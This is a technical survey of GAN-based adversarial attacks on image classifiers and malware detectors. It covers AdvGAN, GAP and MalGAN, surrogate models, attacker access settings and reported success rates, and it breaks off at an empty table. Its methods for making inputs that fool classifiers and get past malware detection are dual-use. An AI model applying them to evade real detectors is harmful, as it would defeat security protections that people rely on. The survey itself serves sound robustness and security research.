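# How adversarial examples made with GANs transfer between classifiers under white-box, grey-box and black-box access

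## What is a GAN-based adversarial example, and what does it mean for it to transfer?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered or built so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it but a person still labels it correctly. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other until one can produce realistic artificial data. Since about 2017, researchers have used GANs to train generator networks whose outputs a classifier mislabels. Such an output transfers if a second classifier that wasn't used in training the generator also mislabels it. Most of this research concerns images.

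### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes an array of pixel values and computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the class with the highest probability is the predicted label. For example, a network that classifies handwritten digits outputs ten probabilities, one for each digit from 0 to 9.

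Training needs a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. This number is the loss, and the usual choice is cross-entropy,

$$\ell(f(x), y) = -\log p_y,$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the classifier $f$ gives to the true class $y$ of the image $x$. A probability of 0.9 for the true class costs 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. The training procedure computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights and shifts the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker can run the same machinery in reverse: keep the weights fixed, take the gradient with respect to the pixels, and change the pixels so that the loss rises.

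The change has to stay small, or the true label might change as well. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, give a formal definition. Let $o(x)$ be the label that people would give to an image. A perturbation-based adversarial example is an image $x$ within a distance $\epsilon$ of some test image $x'$ such that

$$f(x') = o(x') = o(x) \neq f(x).$$

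The classifier labels the original image correctly but mislabels the altered one, even though people see the same thing in both.

The distance $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Most authors measure it with the $L_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) set $\epsilon$ at 10 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A pixel value of 120 can then become anything from 110 to 130, a shift of at most 4% of the full range, and every pixel can change by the full 10 at once.

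Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use a linear model to explain why small changes to an image can be enough to fool a classifier. The model's score is the dot product $w^\top x$ of weights and pixel values. Suppose the attacker changes each of the $n$ pixel values by $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The score then grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights. The effect on the score grows with the number of pixel values, even though none changes by more than $\epsilon$, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values.

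Budgets differ between datasets. On MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, attackers often allow themselves 0.25 or 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 64 or 77 on the scale to 255. These are large changes, but MNIST images are almost pure black and white, and Goodfellow and colleagues point out that people still read the digits without difficulty at 0.25. Attacks on MNIST and attacks on photographs therefore work under different limits, and their success rates are not directly comparable.

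Attacks also differ in their aim. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label counts as success, so the attacker raises the loss for the true class. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a class $t$ in advance, such as "yield" for a picture of a stop sign, and lowers the loss for $t$.

### A gradient for each image, or one generator for all

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. It takes one step of full size:

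$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \ell(f(x), y)\right).$$

An iterative version, I-FGSM, takes several smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each and clipping the result to keep it within the budget. Both methods compute the perturbation from scratch for every image, which requires the classifier's gradients.

A generator moves this work to a training phase. The generator $G$ is a separate network that takes an image $x$ and outputs a perturbation $G(x)$. During training, the attacker scales the perturbation to the budget, adds it to the image, feeds the result to the classifier, and backpropagates the loss through the frozen classifier to update the weights of $G$. After training on many images, $G$ can perturb a new one in a single forward pass. Poursaeed and colleagues note that the attacker can then discard the classifier. They also train generators on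 a fixed random pattern instead of an image, which yields a universal perturbation, a single pattern that misleads the classifier on most images.

In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) reported that their trained generator produced 1,000 adversarial examples in less than 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for an attack that optimised each image at length. The generator's time excludes training, so its speed matters most to an attacker who wants many examples.

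### The GAN game

The original GAN had nothing to do with attacks. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, wanted a network that could produce new samples resembling a set of training data. Their generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into an image. A second network, the discriminator $D$, receives an image and outputs the probability that it came from the real data. The two play the game

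$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

The first term is high when the discriminator gives real images a high probability of being real, and the second is high when it gives generated images a low probability. Training therefore adjusts $D$ to raise the sum and $G$ to lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. In practice, training alternates between one or a few discriminator steps and one generator step. With unlimited capacity and ideal training, the game ends when generated images follow the same distribution as real ones, and the discriminator can do no better than output 1/2 for every image.

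Standard GAN training doesn't reward the generator for images that the target classifier mislabels. A perfect GAN would produce ordinary images, and a good classifier would label most of them correctly. To use GANs for attacks, researchers have added different ways to cause misclassification.

### Three designs under one name

AdvGAN, the system of Xiao and colleagues, pairs a generator of perturbations with a discriminator. The perturbed image goes to both the classifier under attack and the discriminator, which learns to tell perturbed images from real ones. The generator's loss combines a term for misleading the classifier, a GAN term meant to keep the images realistic, and a penalty on large perturbations.

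**A perturbation generator without a discriminator.** Poursaeed and colleagues train a generator only to mislead the classifier, without a discriminator. For untargeted attacks, their loss is $-\log \mathcal{H}$, where $\mathcal{H}$ is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output and the true label, so the loss falls as the classifier gets worse. If the norm of the generator's output exceeds the budget $\epsilon$, they multiply the output by $\epsilon$ divided by its norm, which brings it exactly within the budget. They also tried adding a discriminator's loss and got worse results. The method is not strictly a GAN, but *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) groups it with AdvGAN as a "generation-based" attack.

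In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer and colleagues (2019) describe a generator and a "discriminator", but their discriminator is an ordinary pretrained classifier with frozen weights. It outputs class probabilities and is not trained to tell real images from altered ones, so their attack belongs with that of Poursaeed and colleagues.

Song and colleagues use a GAN to synthesise the whole image instead of perturbing an existing one. They define an unrestricted adversarial example as any image that looks legitimate to people and whose human-judged label, $o(x)$, differs from the classifier's label, $f(x)$. They train a GAN to produce images of a requested class, then search over its noise input for an image that should show, say, a 3 but that the classifier reads as something else. Because there is no original image, they can't rely on a limit on the perturbation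 to preserve the true label. Instead, five crowd workers labelled each image and the majority decided. As a check, they ran the same procedure on ordinary MNIST digits, where the majority vote matched the recorded label 99.6% of the time.

They train their GAN without the classifier and use the classifier only in the search, which they must repeat for each example. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) presents a method that instead trains an existing GAN further against the target classifier. The GAN can then produce an example in one forward pass.

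### Transfer and how to count it

Transfer involves two classifiers. The attacker holds one, the surrogate $f_s$, and trains the generator or computes the gradients against it. The other is the target $f_t$, which the attacker wants to mislead. An untargeted adversarial example with true label $y$ transfers if $f_t(x_{adv}) \neq y$, given that $f_s(x_{adv}) \neq y$. A targeted one transfers only if both classifiers assign it to the chosen class $t$. Surrogates matter most when the attacker cannot compute the target's gradients, which depends on whether access is white-box, grey-box or black-box.

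An attack's success on the surrogate is a poor guide to its success on the target. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of attacks on 1,000 photographs with a budget of 16. I-FGSM examples made on the network ResNet-50 misled that network 99.6% of the time. They misled VGG-16, another convolutional network, 36.5% of the time, and a vision transformer, which has a quite different architecture, only 7.5% of the time. Single-step FGSM misled ResNet-50 only 49.2% of the time, but it did better than I-FGSM on VGG-16 (54.6%) and the vision transformer (11.9%).

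These percentages are attack success rates, meaning the share of adversarial inputs to which the target gives a label other than the true one. For a targeted attack, the rate is the share that the target assigns to the chosen class. Many papers on generators instead report a fooling rate, which *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) defines as the proportion of images whose label changes under the perturbation, whether or not the original label was correct. Poursaeed and colleagues observe that the fooling rate closely tracks the accuracy after an attack if the classifier is accurate on clean images. If it is not, the two measures of success differ, as shown by an invented case with ten images, of which the classifier labels eight correctly and two wrongly before the attack.

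| Images | Label before the attack | Label after the attack | Counts towards attack success rate | Counts towards fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | right | wrong | yes | yes |
| 6 to 8 | right | right | no | no |
| 9 and 10 | wrong | the same wrong label | yes | no |
| **Total** | | | **7 of 10 (70%)** | **5 of 10 (50%)** |

The attack success rate counts images 9 and 10 as successes, although the attack did not change their predicted labels. Without an attack, the attack success rate would be 20% and the fooling rate zero. However, the fooling rate also counts changes that correct the classifier's mistakes. If the perturbation had changed image 10's label from wrong to right, the fooling rate would have risen to 60%.

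Naseer and colleagues report both the fooling rate and the remaining accuracy for the same images, so their results show how the two measures differ. With a budget of 10, one of their generators changed 47.12% of the labels given by the classifier VGG-19 and left 46.68% of the images correctly labelled. VGG-19 therefore mislabelled 53.32%, about six points more than the fooling rate. Random Gaussian noise changed 23.59% of the labels and left 64.65% of the images correct. If every mislabelled image counts as a success, plain noise has an attack success rate of 35.35%, and an attack that reached 40% in this setting would be weak. At a budget of 32, the generator changed 87.08% of the labels and VGG-19 mislabelled 88.04% of the images, a difference of less than one point.

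The two measures agree if the test uses only images that every classifier in the experiment labels correctly before the attack, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) did in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*. In the invented case, both would be 5 out of 8, or 62.5%. Inputs that a GAN generates from scratch have no original version, so only the attack success rate applies to them, and it depends on people's judgement of the true label.

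Gu and colleagues define "fooling rate" in another way, as the share of the examples fooling the surrogate that also fool the target. A weak attack can score high on this measure. For example, an attack that fooled the surrogate on only 20 of 100 images, and the target on 15 of those 20, would score 75%.

### Early history of transfer

Szegedy and colleagues first observed transfer in 2013, on MNIST. Adversarial examples made for one network often misled others with different settings, and even networks trained on a separate part of the data. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (February 2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues used transfer to attack classifiers that companies hosted online. They sent inputs to the target, trained a surrogate on the labels it returned, and made adversarial examples on the surrogate. A network hosted by MetaMind mislabelled 84.24% of them.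 Goodfellow's overview *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) explains that training the surrogate on the target's labels relies less on luck than training it independently, because the surrogate learns the target's own decision boundary.

In May of the same year Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, found that adversarial examples transfer between quite different kinds of model. Examples made for a logistic regression misled a support vector machine 91.43% of the time and a decision tree 87.42% of the time. Deep neural networks were misled less often, between 0.82% and 38.27% of the time, depending on which model the examples were made for. With 800 queries and a logistic regression as the surrogate, the researchers got classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google to mislabel 96.19% and 88.94% of the adversarial examples.

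Liu and colleagues then moved from digits to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Untargeted examples transferred easily, and a second network correctly labelled only 5% to 39% of the images made with their optimisation attack. The perturbations were large, though, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 on the 0-to-255 scale, more than twice the change that a budget of 10 allows for any pixel. Targeted examples almost never kept their chosen label on a second network until Liu and colleagues optimised them against several surrogates at once. Some of their images also misled Clarifai.com, a commercial service, although they did not know its model or training data and did not query it to build their surrogates.

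All these attacks computed each adversarial input separately. Attacks that used generators appeared in 2017. Besides the work of Poursaeed and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues cite two others from that year, a feed-forward network by Baluja and Fischer that perturbs images and a GAN by Hu and Tan that disguises malware.

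## What does the attacker know in the white-box, grey-box and black-box settings?

A white-box attacker has the target classifier's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker has neither, and a grey-box attacker has partial information about the classifier. But researchers use these names for very different attackers. Some black-box attackers can send the target millions of inputs, while others have no contact with it before the attack. Two success rates are comparable only if the attackers had the same access, so it helps to describe each kind of access separately.

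### The items of access

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, write the attacker's knowledge as

$$\kappa = (\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, w),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the target's training data, $\mathcal{X}$ the set of input features, $f$ the learning algorithm together with the loss it minimises, and $w$ the weights. Their white-box attacker has all four. Their black-box attacker has $(\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{X}, \hat{f}, \hat{w})$, where a hat marks a stand-in. This attacker knows the features, but has to collect other data, pick a type of classifier and train it to get some weights.

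An attacker who knows the target's architecture and weights can compute its gradients. An attacker who knows only the architecture cannot, but can still train a network of the same design. Knowledge of the training data includes the label set, which is the list of classes the target can output. Without this list, an attacker cannot train a surrogate for the same task or choose a class for a targeted attack.

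The features are the quantities the classifier takes as input. For an image classifier they are usually the pixels, so the attacker already knows them. A malware detector might check only which system functions a program calls, and an attacker who doesn't know this cannot tell which changes to the program will affect the detector's output.

This list also omits the defence and what the attacker can learn by querying the target. A defence might be a filter that removes noise from an image before the classifier receives it. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 survey, counts an attacker as white-box only if they know any such defence as well as the model. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) sort 164 black-box attacks by whether the attacker can query the target, what the target returns, and the quantity and quality of the attacker's data. The target may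 return only a label, the scores of the top few classes, or the scores of all classes.

The number of queries the attacker can make also matters. An online service may charge for each query, limit the rate or detect a suspicious pattern. Suya and colleagues instead describe an attacker who runs the target on their own hardware, where encryption protects the weights but nothing limits the number of queries.

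Attacks that use more access are sometimes weaker in practice. Suya and colleagues adapted an existing method to targets that return the scores of the top few classes. The adapted method beat earlier attacks for that setting, but it did worse than attacks for the setting where the target returns only a label, which researchers have studied much more.

### Access for training and access for use

AdvGAN needs the target's architecture and weights to train its generator, but not to create adversarial examples with the trained generator. Xiao and colleagues named this setting "semi-whitebox". Poursaeed and colleagues train their generators under the same conditions but don't use the term.

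The "semi" in "semi-white-box" means that the attacker needs access to the classifier only while training the generator. During that time, the attacker needs as much knowledge as any white-box attacker. Someone who had a copy of the classifier for a week could train a generator and keep using it after losing the copy. If the operator then retrained the classifier, the generator's outputs would have to transfer from the old weights to the new ones.

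Some attacks query the target only during training. MalGAN, the malware attack introduced in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (Hu and Tan, 2017), queries the target while its generator trains, as does the black-box version of AdvGAN. Neither needs further queries to produce a new adversarial example, whereas an attack that relies on queries alone must refine each example with a new series of queries.

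### Competing definitions of grey-box

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2020) write in *Online Alternate Generator against Adversarial Attacks* that "Gray-box attacks have more than one definition", and describe three, by Taran and colleagues, Zheng and Hong, and Guo and colleagues. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (2021), a review of attacks on systems such as brain-computer interfaces, gives a fourth, in which the attacker knows some of the training data but not the model.

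| Definition | Architecture | Weights | Other knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | known | known | defence unknown |
| Taran and colleagues | known | unknown | training data and output labels known, defence unknown |
| Zheng and Hong | known | unknown | type of defence known, but not its parameters |
| *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* | unknown | unknown | at least part of the training data known |

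The definition of Guo and colleagues is common in work on defences. Li and colleagues, *Adversarial Defense based on Structure-to-Signal Autoencoders* (2018) and *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) all use it. *Feature Losses* also lists the reverse case, in which the attacker knows the defence but not the network. *Code-Bridged Classifier (CBC)* (Behnia, Mirzaeian and colleagues, 2020) also proposes a defence, but its grey-box attacker knows only the architecture. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks in computer vision, classes an attack as grey-box if the attacker either knows the architecture but not the weights or has access to similar training data.

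These definitions lead to different experiments. An attacker who has the weights but doesn't know the defence can compute exact gradients for the undefended classifier, so the experiment measures how well the adversarial examples survive the defence. A defence may hold up well in this experiment because the attacker doesn't know about it. An attacker who has only the architecture must train a new network, and the examples have to transfer from that network to the target. A high success rate then depends on how closely the two networks agree.

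Some authors use "grey-box" for attacks that others call black-box. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) applies it to an attacker who queries the target to build a more accurate copy. The review of physiological computing counts the same attack as black-box. In its taxonomy of attacks, the US standards agency NIST (2025) uses grey-box for a range of cases, in which an attacker might know the architecture but not the weights, the whole model but not its training data, or only the features. Because the term can mean different things, *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) recommends that every grey-box attack come with a statement of what the attacker does and doesn't know.

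### Black-box attacks with and without queries

The term "black-box" is clearer about what the attacker knows of the model's internals than about whether the attacker can query the model. NIST defines a black-box attacker as one who has little or no knowledge of the system but may be able to query it. Demontis and colleagues allow no queries and call this the most realistic case. Suya and colleagues give the example of a malware author who can't query the victim's detector, and so finds out whether the malware gets past it only by launching the attack.

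Wang and colleagues divide black-box attacks into three types. Score-based attacks use the target's scores, decision-based attacks use only its labels, and transfer-based attacks don't interact with the target at all. Attacks that query the target to train a surrogate don't fit neatly into any one type, because they rely on both queries and transfer. Suya and colleagues call them hybrid attacks. By that definition, MalGAN and the black-box version of AdvGAN are hybrids, while the transfer experiments of Poursaeed and colleagues and of Naseer and colleagues use pure transfer attacks.

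Xiao and colleagues train their generator against a surrogate, and its outputs succeed only if the target mislabels them too. This is transfer in the ordinary sense, although they have fitted the surrogate closely to the target. They themselves describe the method as a black-box attack that works "without depending on transferability".

### Surrogate, substitute, distilled model and shadow model

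The easiest way to get a surrogate is to download a trained classifier. Demontis and colleagues instead describe an attacker who collects a surrogate dataset, ideally from the same distribution as the target's training data, and trains a classifier on it.

Neither method requires queries. With queries, the attacker can train the surrogate on the target's own outputs. "Substitute" is the word that Papernot and colleagues used for a surrogate of this kind in their attack on online classifiers. Their attacker starts with a small set of inputs, such as ten images of each digit, and trains the substitute $F$ on the labels that the target gives them. For each image $x$, the attacker then creates another,

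$$x' = x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(J_F(x)[\tilde{O}(x)]\right),$$

where $\tilde{O}(x)$ is the target's label for $x$, $J_F(x)[\tilde{O}(x)]$ is the gradient of the substitute's output for that label with respect to the pixels, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the step. The step moves the image in a direction in which the substitute's output changes, where more labels from the target are likely to be informative. The target labels the new images, and the attacker retrains the substitute and repeats the process.

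Each round doubles the set, so 100 images become 3,200 after five rounds. Papernot and colleagues also tried choosing the queries with random noise, but the substitutes failed to learn from those queries. The number, type and size of the substitute's layers made relatively little difference to the attack. An attacker therefore needs to know what kind of data the target classifies, such as images, but not how its designers built it.

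Xiao and colleagues call their surrogate a distilled model, after network distillation, a method for training one network to reproduce another's outputs. If $b$ is the target and $f$ the distilled model, they minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{H}(f(x), b(x)),$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the cross-entropy between the two outputs. The formula works whether $b(x)$ is a full set of probabilities or a single label, but probabilities carry more information. Xiao and colleagues use images that were not in the target's training data. In what they call static distillation, they fit $f$ once on ordinary images and then train the generator against it. In dynamic distillation, they alternate between the two, querying the target on the generator's latest adversarial images and updating $f$ with the answers. The dynamic version had a higher success rate on all five networks they tested.

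The term "shadow model" comes from research on privacy. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) wanted to find out whether a particular record, such as a patient's hospital discharge, was in a target classifier's training data. They trained several shadow models using the same learning algorithm or commercial training service as the target, on data that was similar to the target's but shared no records with it. Because they had chosen the data, they knew which records each shadow model had trained on, so they could train another classifier to recognise how a model's outputs differ between records in its training data and other records.

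*ML-Leaks* (2018) later simplified the method, using a single shadow model and dropping the need to know the target's structure.

A substitute is trained to reproduce the target's outputs, whereas a shadow model is meant to replicate how the target was trained. The substitute can have a different architecture as long as its decision boundary lies close to the target's. Shokri and colleagues state that shadow models "must be trained in a similar way to the target model", which usually requires knowing the algorithm or having access to the same service. A shadow model can also serve as a surrogate for making adversarial examples. For instance, an attacker could train a shadow model with the target's architecture on a separate half of the same dataset. That attacker would be a grey-box attacker under several of the definitions above.

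Experiments often give the attacker a surrogate that resembles the target more than a real attacker could expect. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (2021) points out that most studies use the same label set and training data for both models. Transfer can be much less successful without shared data, and the drop in success does not follow the degree of overlap as one might expect. A test between two public ImageNet classifiers therefore favours the attacker, even if the attacker never queries the target.

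### What the attackers had in four sets of experiments

*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* is unusually explicit about access. Under the heading "Rules of the Game", Naseer and colleagues define three settings:

- White-box: the attacker has the target's architecture and weights and knows the distribution of its training data.
- Black-box: the attacker doesn't know the target's architecture but has another classifier trained on the same distribution.
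- Cross-domain black-box: the attacker knows neither the target's label set nor its data distribution, and has no classifier trained for the target's task. The surrogate may come from a quite different field.

In the cross-domain setting, the attacker trained generators on paintings, comics or X-rays against ChexNet, a chest X-ray classifier, and tested the generators on ImageNet classifiers. In other experiments, the attacker trained a generator on paintings against ResNet-152, which is itself an ImageNet classifier. This attacker had no ImageNet images to train the generator on, but the surrogate was trained on ImageNet and shared the target's 1,000 classes. The generator's training images and the surrogate's training data are therefore separate assumptions, and "trained on paintings" describes only the first.

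The table compares these experiments with those of Xiao and colleagues (AdvGAN), Poursaeed and colleagues (GAP), and Hu and Tan (MalGAN). It leaves out tests against defences.

| Experiment | Target's weights | Target's training data | Target's label set | Queries while training | Generator trained against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, semi-white-box | known | available | known | not needed | the target |
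| Xiao and colleagues, black-box, static | unknown | separate images | known | on ordinary images | a distilled model |
| Xiao and colleagues, black-box, dynamic | unknown | separate images | known | on ordinary and adversarial images | a distilled model, updated during training |
| Poursaeed and colleagues, main attack | known | available | known | not needed | the target |
| Poursaeed and colleagues, transfer | unknown | available | known | none | another ImageNet classifier |
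| Naseer and colleagues, ResNet-152 and paintings | unknown | behind the surrogate only | known | none | another ImageNet classifier |
| Naseer and colleagues, cross-domain | unknown | unavailable | unknown | none | ChexNet |
| Hu and Tan, shared data | unknown | available | known | labels only | a substitute detector |
| Hu and Tan, separate data | unknown | separate sample | known | labels only | a substitute detector |

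An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture can also happen to use a surrogate with a similar one. Poursaeed and colleagues tested several pairs of networks, including VGG-16 and VGG-19, which belong to the same family and differ by three layers. Transfer is much easier in this case than with a surrogate from another family.

Hu and Tan call their attacker black-box, but the attacker knows the detector's features, namely which of 160 system functions a program calls. They argue that a malware author could discover the type of feature by swapping function names between harmless and malicious programs and checking whether the verdicts change. Demontis and colleagues would still call an attack black-box if the attacker knew the features, whereas NIST lists this knowledge as a common grey-box assumption. In one of the two experiments, the attacker also trains on the same programs as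 the detector. Hu and Tan concede that real attackers and antivirus companies would not have identical data, though their collections might overlap. Detection fell to between zero and about 2% in both experiments.

The attack can also take more than three million queries. In Hu and Tan's experiment with shared data, the attacker trains on about 32,000 malicious programs for up to 100 passes, and the detector labels a new adversarial version of each program in every pass. A strict query limit could block MalGAN's training without stopping the attacks by Papernot and colleagues, which use 800 queries.

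## How well does the attack work when the generator is trained on the target itself?

AdvGAN's semi-white-box attack and GAP, the main attack of Poursaeed and colleagues, both train the generator against the target itself. In the original experiments, perturbations made for individual images fooled undefended classifiers about 80% to 100% of the time at the papers' main limits on perturbation size.

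### AdvGAN's three losses

AdvGAN trains a generator $G$ and a discriminator $D$ while keeping the weights of the target $f$ fixed. Both $D$ and $f$ receive the altered image $x + G(x)$, and gradients from both flow back to the generator.

The fooling loss measures how far the target is from giving the label $t$ that the attacker has chosen:

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} = \mathbb{E}_x\, \ell(f(x + G(x)), t).$$

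An untargeted attack uses the true label instead and reverses the sign. The GAN loss has the usual form, except that the generator starts from an image rather than from noise:

$$\mathcal{L}_{GAN} = \mathbb{E}_x \log D(x) + \mathbb{E}_x \log(1 - D(x + G(x))).$$

Xiao and colleagues take the real images for the discriminator's loss term from the original image's class. If the attacker wants the target to classify a 3 as an 8, the discriminator compares the altered 3 with real 3s, so this term penalizes changes that make the digit look like an 8.

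The hinge loss limits the size of the perturbation. It uses the $L_2$ norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and a bound $c$ that the attacker sets:

$$\mathcal{L}_{hinge} = \mathbb{E}_x \max(0, \|G(x)\|_2 - c).$$

The full objective is a weighted sum, which training lowers with respect to $G$ and raises with respect to $D$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{adv} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{GAN} + \beta \mathcal{L}_{hinge}.$$

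The hinge loss does not enforce a budget on individual pixels. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.3 stays within a pixel budget of 0.3 and gives an $L_2$ norm of 8.4, while turning one black pixel white exceeds that budget with a norm of only 1. An attack with a pixel budget therefore needs a separate limit. *NODE-AdvGAN* (Xie, Wu and He, 2024), a later variant, clips every value of the perturbation to the budget before adding it to the image.

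For their experiments, Xiao and colleagues replaced two of the formulas. Their fooling loss, which they took from Carlini and Wagner, compares logits directly:

$$\max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\; 0\right),$$

where $z_i$ is the target's logit for class $i$. The loss is zero as soon as the chosen class has the highest score. They also used a least-squares GAN loss, in which the generator's part is $(1 - D(x + G(x)))^2$, because it makes training more stable. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PAR-AdvGAN*, make the same substitution and explain that the gradient of $\log(1 - D)$ becomes very large when $D$ is close to 1. They present this as a departure from AdvGAN, although AdvGAN's own experiments already used squares.

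### One image through the loss

Suppose a classifier distinguishes only the digits 3, 5 and 8, and the attacker wants it to label an image of a 3 as an 8. The bound $c$ is 3.0, and both weights, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, are 1. The table shows the losses used in the experiments for this image at two points in training, with invented numbers.

| | Early in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for 3, 5 and 8 | 2.0, 0.2, 1.5 | 1.6, 0.3, 1.9 |
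| Discriminator's output for the altered image | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Norm of the perturbation | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Fooling loss | 0.50 | 0 |
| GAN loss (generator's part) | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Hinge loss | 0.20 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1.06** | **0.25** |

Early in training, the target's score for 3 is still half a point higher than its score for 8, and this gap makes up nearly half of the total loss. The perturbation's norm is slightly over its bound, so the hinge loss adds 0.2 and pushes the generator towards a smaller perturbation. Later, the target labels the altered image 8 and the perturbation's norm is within the bound, so only the GAN loss still affects the generator on this image.

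Cross-entropy, by contrast, would not reach zero. The probability of an 8 is 0.34 in the first column and 0.51 in the second, so the loss would fall from 1.07 to 0.66. Training would keep raising the probability of an 8 even though the attack had already succeeded.

### AdvGAN's success rates

The budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 8 on the 0-to-255 scale for CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. Xiao and colleagues report these rates for classifiers without a defence:

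| Dataset | Target | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Model A | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| MNIST | Model B | 99.2% | 97.1% |
| MNIST | Model C | 99.1% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | 92.4% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-34 | 95.0% | 99.3% |

The attacks were targeted, so a mistake counts only if the classifier picks the class that the attacker chose. The classifier's ordinary mistakes therefore add little to these rates.

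Xiao and colleagues also attacked Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, using 100 larger photographs (299 by 299 pixels) from a 2017 competition. They chose a random wrong class for each photograph and limited the change to 0.01, or about 2.6 on the 0-to-255 scale if pixel values run from 0 to 1. All 100 attacks succeeded, but an attack with a true success rate of 97% would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding on all 100 images.

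They used the same 100 pairs of images to test whether people could see the difference. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw an original and its altered version for two seconds, then took as long as they liked to choose the more realistic one. Across 500 choices, the 50 workers picked the altered image 49.4% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This does not show that the discriminator made the images realistic, because changes this small are hard to see anyway and the study did not include images from a generator trained without one.

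AdvGAN's time of less than 0.01 seconds per 1,000 examples also depends on the set-up. In *Discriminator-Free Generative Adversarial Attack*, Lu, Hu and colleagues (2021) ran AdvGAN on larger images, one at a time, on an older graphics card. It took roughly 16 to 63 seconds per 1,000 images (16 to 61 images a second). The speed varied with the target, which suggests that they timed the classifier as well as the generator. AdvGAN was still five to ten times as fast as FGSM on the same hardware.

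Lu and colleagues also had much less success with AdvGAN than its creators, even though they trained it against known targets and counted any wrong label as a success. With a perturbation limit of 0.1, about three times the original limit for CIFAR-10, five CIFAR-10 classifiers still labelled 19.1% to 52.7% of the altered images correctly. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, AdvGAN cut the accuracy of GoogLeNet to 16.0% and of DenseNet121 to 10.8%, but did not reduce the accuracy of the other three networks.

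In those three failures, the altered images were almost identical to the originals by every similarity measure that Lu and colleagues used. The generators had apparently learned to produce perturbations close to zero. A zero perturbation fully satisfies two of AdvGAN's three losses, because its norm is within the bound and the discriminator cannot distinguish an exact copy from a real image. Only the fooling loss penalizes this solution. Lu and colleagues attribute the failures to unstable GAN training, but too small a weight on the fooling loss could also cause them.

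### GAP's success rates

GAP avoids this balance between losses, because it has only a fooling loss and nothing rewards the generator for making a smaller perturbation.

Poursaeed and colleagues tried two kinds of generator, a U-Net and a ResNet generator. Both shrink the image and then enlarge it again. The U-Net has shortcut connections between matching layers, while the ResNet generator has residual blocks between the shrinking and enlarging stages, each of which adds its input to its output. The ResNet generator did better in most experiments, and the version for image-specific attacks has six residual blocks.

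The logarithm in GAP's untargeted loss, $-\log \mathcal{H}$, gives more weight in training to images that don't yet fool the target. Suppose the target gives one image a true-class probability of 0.9 and another, which already fools it, a probability of 0.01. If the loss were $-\mathcal{H}$, the gradient with respect to the true class's logit would have a size of 0.10 for the first image and 0.99 for the second, so the second would have far more influence on training. The logarithm divides each gradient by $\mathcal{H}$, which is 0.105 for the first image and 4.6 for the second, so the sizes become 0.95 and 0.21.

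An alternative untargeted loss minimises $\log \mathcal{H}$ with the target's least likely class as the label, and it gave similar results. Targeted attacks use the same formula with the attacker's chosen class. For Inception-v3, a loss based on logits worked best.

Poursaeed and colleagues tested GAP on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. The table shows the fooling rates for untargeted, image-specific perturbations, with the target's remaining accuracy in brackets.

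| Target | Budget of 7 | Budget of 10 | Budget of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
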